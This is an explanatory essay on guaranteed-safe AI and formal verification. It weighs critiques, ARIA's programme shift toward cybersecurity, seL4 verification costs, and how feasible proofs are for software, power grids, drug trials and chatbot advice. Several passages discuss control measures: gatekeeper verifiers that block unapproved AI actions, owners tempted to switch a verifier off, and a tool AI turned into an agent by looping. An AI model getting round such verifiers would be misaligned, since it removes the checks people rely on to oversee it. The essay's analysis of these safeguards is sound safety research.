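In a talk, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof about a world model has not solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds recommends spending the time on threat modelling instead, which means listing what people are worried about and asking why each thing would or would not happen.

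This argument was stronger when proofs took so much labour. A team with 20 person-years might well have learned more from threat modelling than from a proof. If AI writes the proof, the team can spend nearly all its time on the threats and assumptions, then have a program check what follows from them. The formal version still takes extra work, and people may trust it too much because it comes with a proof.

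Making proofs easier to write does not help where nobody knows the relevant facts. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring proof that each sequence made by a DNA synthesis machine is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry. According to the talk, about 40% of the RNA in people is unknown.

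A narrower claim about the same machine is much easier to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. If people supply a list of forbidden sequences, the proof has to cover only software and hardware, not the human body. It would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Other examples from the paper are computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a particular place or for a limited time.

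People can also sometimes avoid specifying the hardest part of a system. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anything without formally defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which nobody can do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole car's behaviour in this way. The proof then needs a model of how often the camera misses someone, so engineers have to measure that rate instead of defining a pedestrian's appearance.

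Even in a well-understood field, people have to collect a lot of knowledge before anyone can prove anything. Ammann's programme funds a team that models drug supply chains, and the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. AI might conduct such interviews faster, but the people who run the supply chains would still have to explain them and correct the model.

Klein accepts the cynic's remark that the seL4 proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But the specification is easier to examine, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation. This advantage shrinks as the specification grows. A definition of harm to a city could easily be longer and harder to understand than the controller it applies to.

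### Whether people will use the system

A guarantee has no effect if people choose a cheaper or more capable system without one. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guarantees can become cheap over time. Thorough testing costs about as much for each new AI system as for the last, whereas people can reuse a specification and a method of proof. This argument works best when the next system does the same job, because a new job needs a new world model.

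Verification need not make software slow. An optimised version of seL4, which the team had not yet verified, took 224 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a similar kernel. Klein estimated that building and verifying another such kernel would take 8 person-years, about twice the estimated effort of building one by ordinary methods. Conventional certification of seL4 to a high security standard would have cost $87 million by an industry rule of thumb, and would have provided much less assurance.

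AI creates demand for proofs as well as supplying them. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer the proven code to handwritten code. Anthropic argues that the usual defences against cyberattacks are no longer sufficient because AI can easily find and exploit bugs. Proving that a class of bugs is absent mostly helps defenders, unlike bug-finding tools, which also help attackers.

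Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can replace advanced AI. People should use conventional software where it does a job better than machine learning, but machine learning will remain better at some jobs, and people will have to manage its risks there separately. Restricting AI to being a tool is also unstable. Somebody can turn the tool into an agent by asking it, in a loop, for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

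Guaranteed-safe AI can address the first point by having a neural network do the job and blocking any action that the verifier cannot approve. This will also block some useful actions, so the system's owner may be tempted to switch the verifier off. The second point is harder to address because one company's safe system does not stop another company from building the loop. Preventing that requires rules that apply to everyone.

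Adoption also takes time. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends, as a lower-risk option, verifying widely used software of less than 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting people to use the verified code. It also recommends other measures that can reach larger codebases sooner. Organisations that did not produce a proof need further evidence before they can rely on it. As Ammann points out, a regulator needs good reason to believe that a company's proof is about the system the company runs.

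### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's programme was trying to make this approach work. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had dropped its plan for specialised AI shortly before applications for the main machine-learning phase closed. General-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably select no team. ARIA put the £18 million for that work into tools instead.

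In the second thesis, from May 2026, Ammann thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to run powerful AI only behind *gatekeepers*, verifiers that must approve what the AI does. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, which includes securing the software that essential services depend on. This could limit the damage from a dangerous AI, but it would not put that AI behind a gatekeeper.

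Cybersecurity comes first in the new plan. Ammann says this is partly because AI is getting better at carrying out cyberattacks and partly because verified software has already succeeded on real machines. In the 2025 announcement, Dalrymple added that results come faster in information technology than in other fields, and that rapid progress in AI meant the programme had to make an impact sooner. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme ends in 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists cybersecurity as open for new funding.

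These decisions suggest different answers to the three questions. The programme's leaders became so confident that AI would learn to find proofs that they stopped funding work on that problem. They became less confident that governments would require guarantees. They also put more money into helping people write and audit specifications and assumptions, on which they expect trust to depend most. The move to cybersecurity is weaker evidence that other fields are too hard to model, since the urgency of cyberattacks would justify the move even if they weren't.

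### Four domains compared

Ammann expects benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas such as balancing power grids and designing clinical trials. The table compares these two areas with a software library and advice to a person.

| Domain | Example of a claim | Can people state it precisely? | Can people model what it depends on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | No input makes it crash | Yes | Mostly, from the processor's manual |
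| Power grid | Reserves cover every failure in the model | Yes | Equipment fairly well, weather and customers less well |
| Drug trial | A useless drug passes at most 5% of the time | Yes | The statistics well, the biology only partly |
| Advice to a person | The advice does no harm | No | No |

AI has made it feasible to prove that a software library never crashes, even if nobody would have paid experts to spend years on the proof. Proving that the library does its job requires a separate specification, which is easier to write for some libraries than for others. For a compression library, the specification can require that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but for a library that improves photographs, it would have to define what makes a photograph look better.

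A power grid with 300 power stations has 300 ways for one station to fail, 44,850 ways for two to fail together and about 4.5 million ways for three. An AI may be able to prove that the reserves cover all of these cases, which are too many for any team of engineers to check by hand. But if ten stations depend on the same gas pipeline, one fault can shut down all ten. The proof does not cover this unless somebody knows about the pipeline and includes it in the model.

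In a drug trial, researchers might measure ten independent outcomes and call the drug effective if any of them passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate. A useless drug would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Lowering each test's false-positive rate to 0.5% brings the total below 5%. Modern trials can have much more complicated rules, such as dropping a treatment partway through, and AI-written proofs could make it practical to verify the error rate of each design. The proofs could not show that the drug has no rare side effects, or that patients took their pills. For scientific models of this kind, Ammann suggests that people may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct.

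Advice to a person is the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone can depend on almost anything about their life, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. People could instead forbid the AI from giving advice it believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A rule that is easier to define, such as a ban on recommending doses of medicine, would block some useful answers and still allow the chatbot to tell someone to ignore chest pain.

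AI-written proofs can still establish narrower facts about such a chatbot, for example that its software never sends one user's messages to another, or that every answer passes through a filter before the user sees it. They cannot show that the filter recognises bad advice.

Critics complain that supporters of guaranteed-safe AI point to well-understood fields to argue that it is feasible, but to powerful general-purpose AI to argue that it is necessary. Supporters reply that many narrow applications could together do much of what people want from AI. Each application would need its own specification and world model, and people would have to audit all of them.
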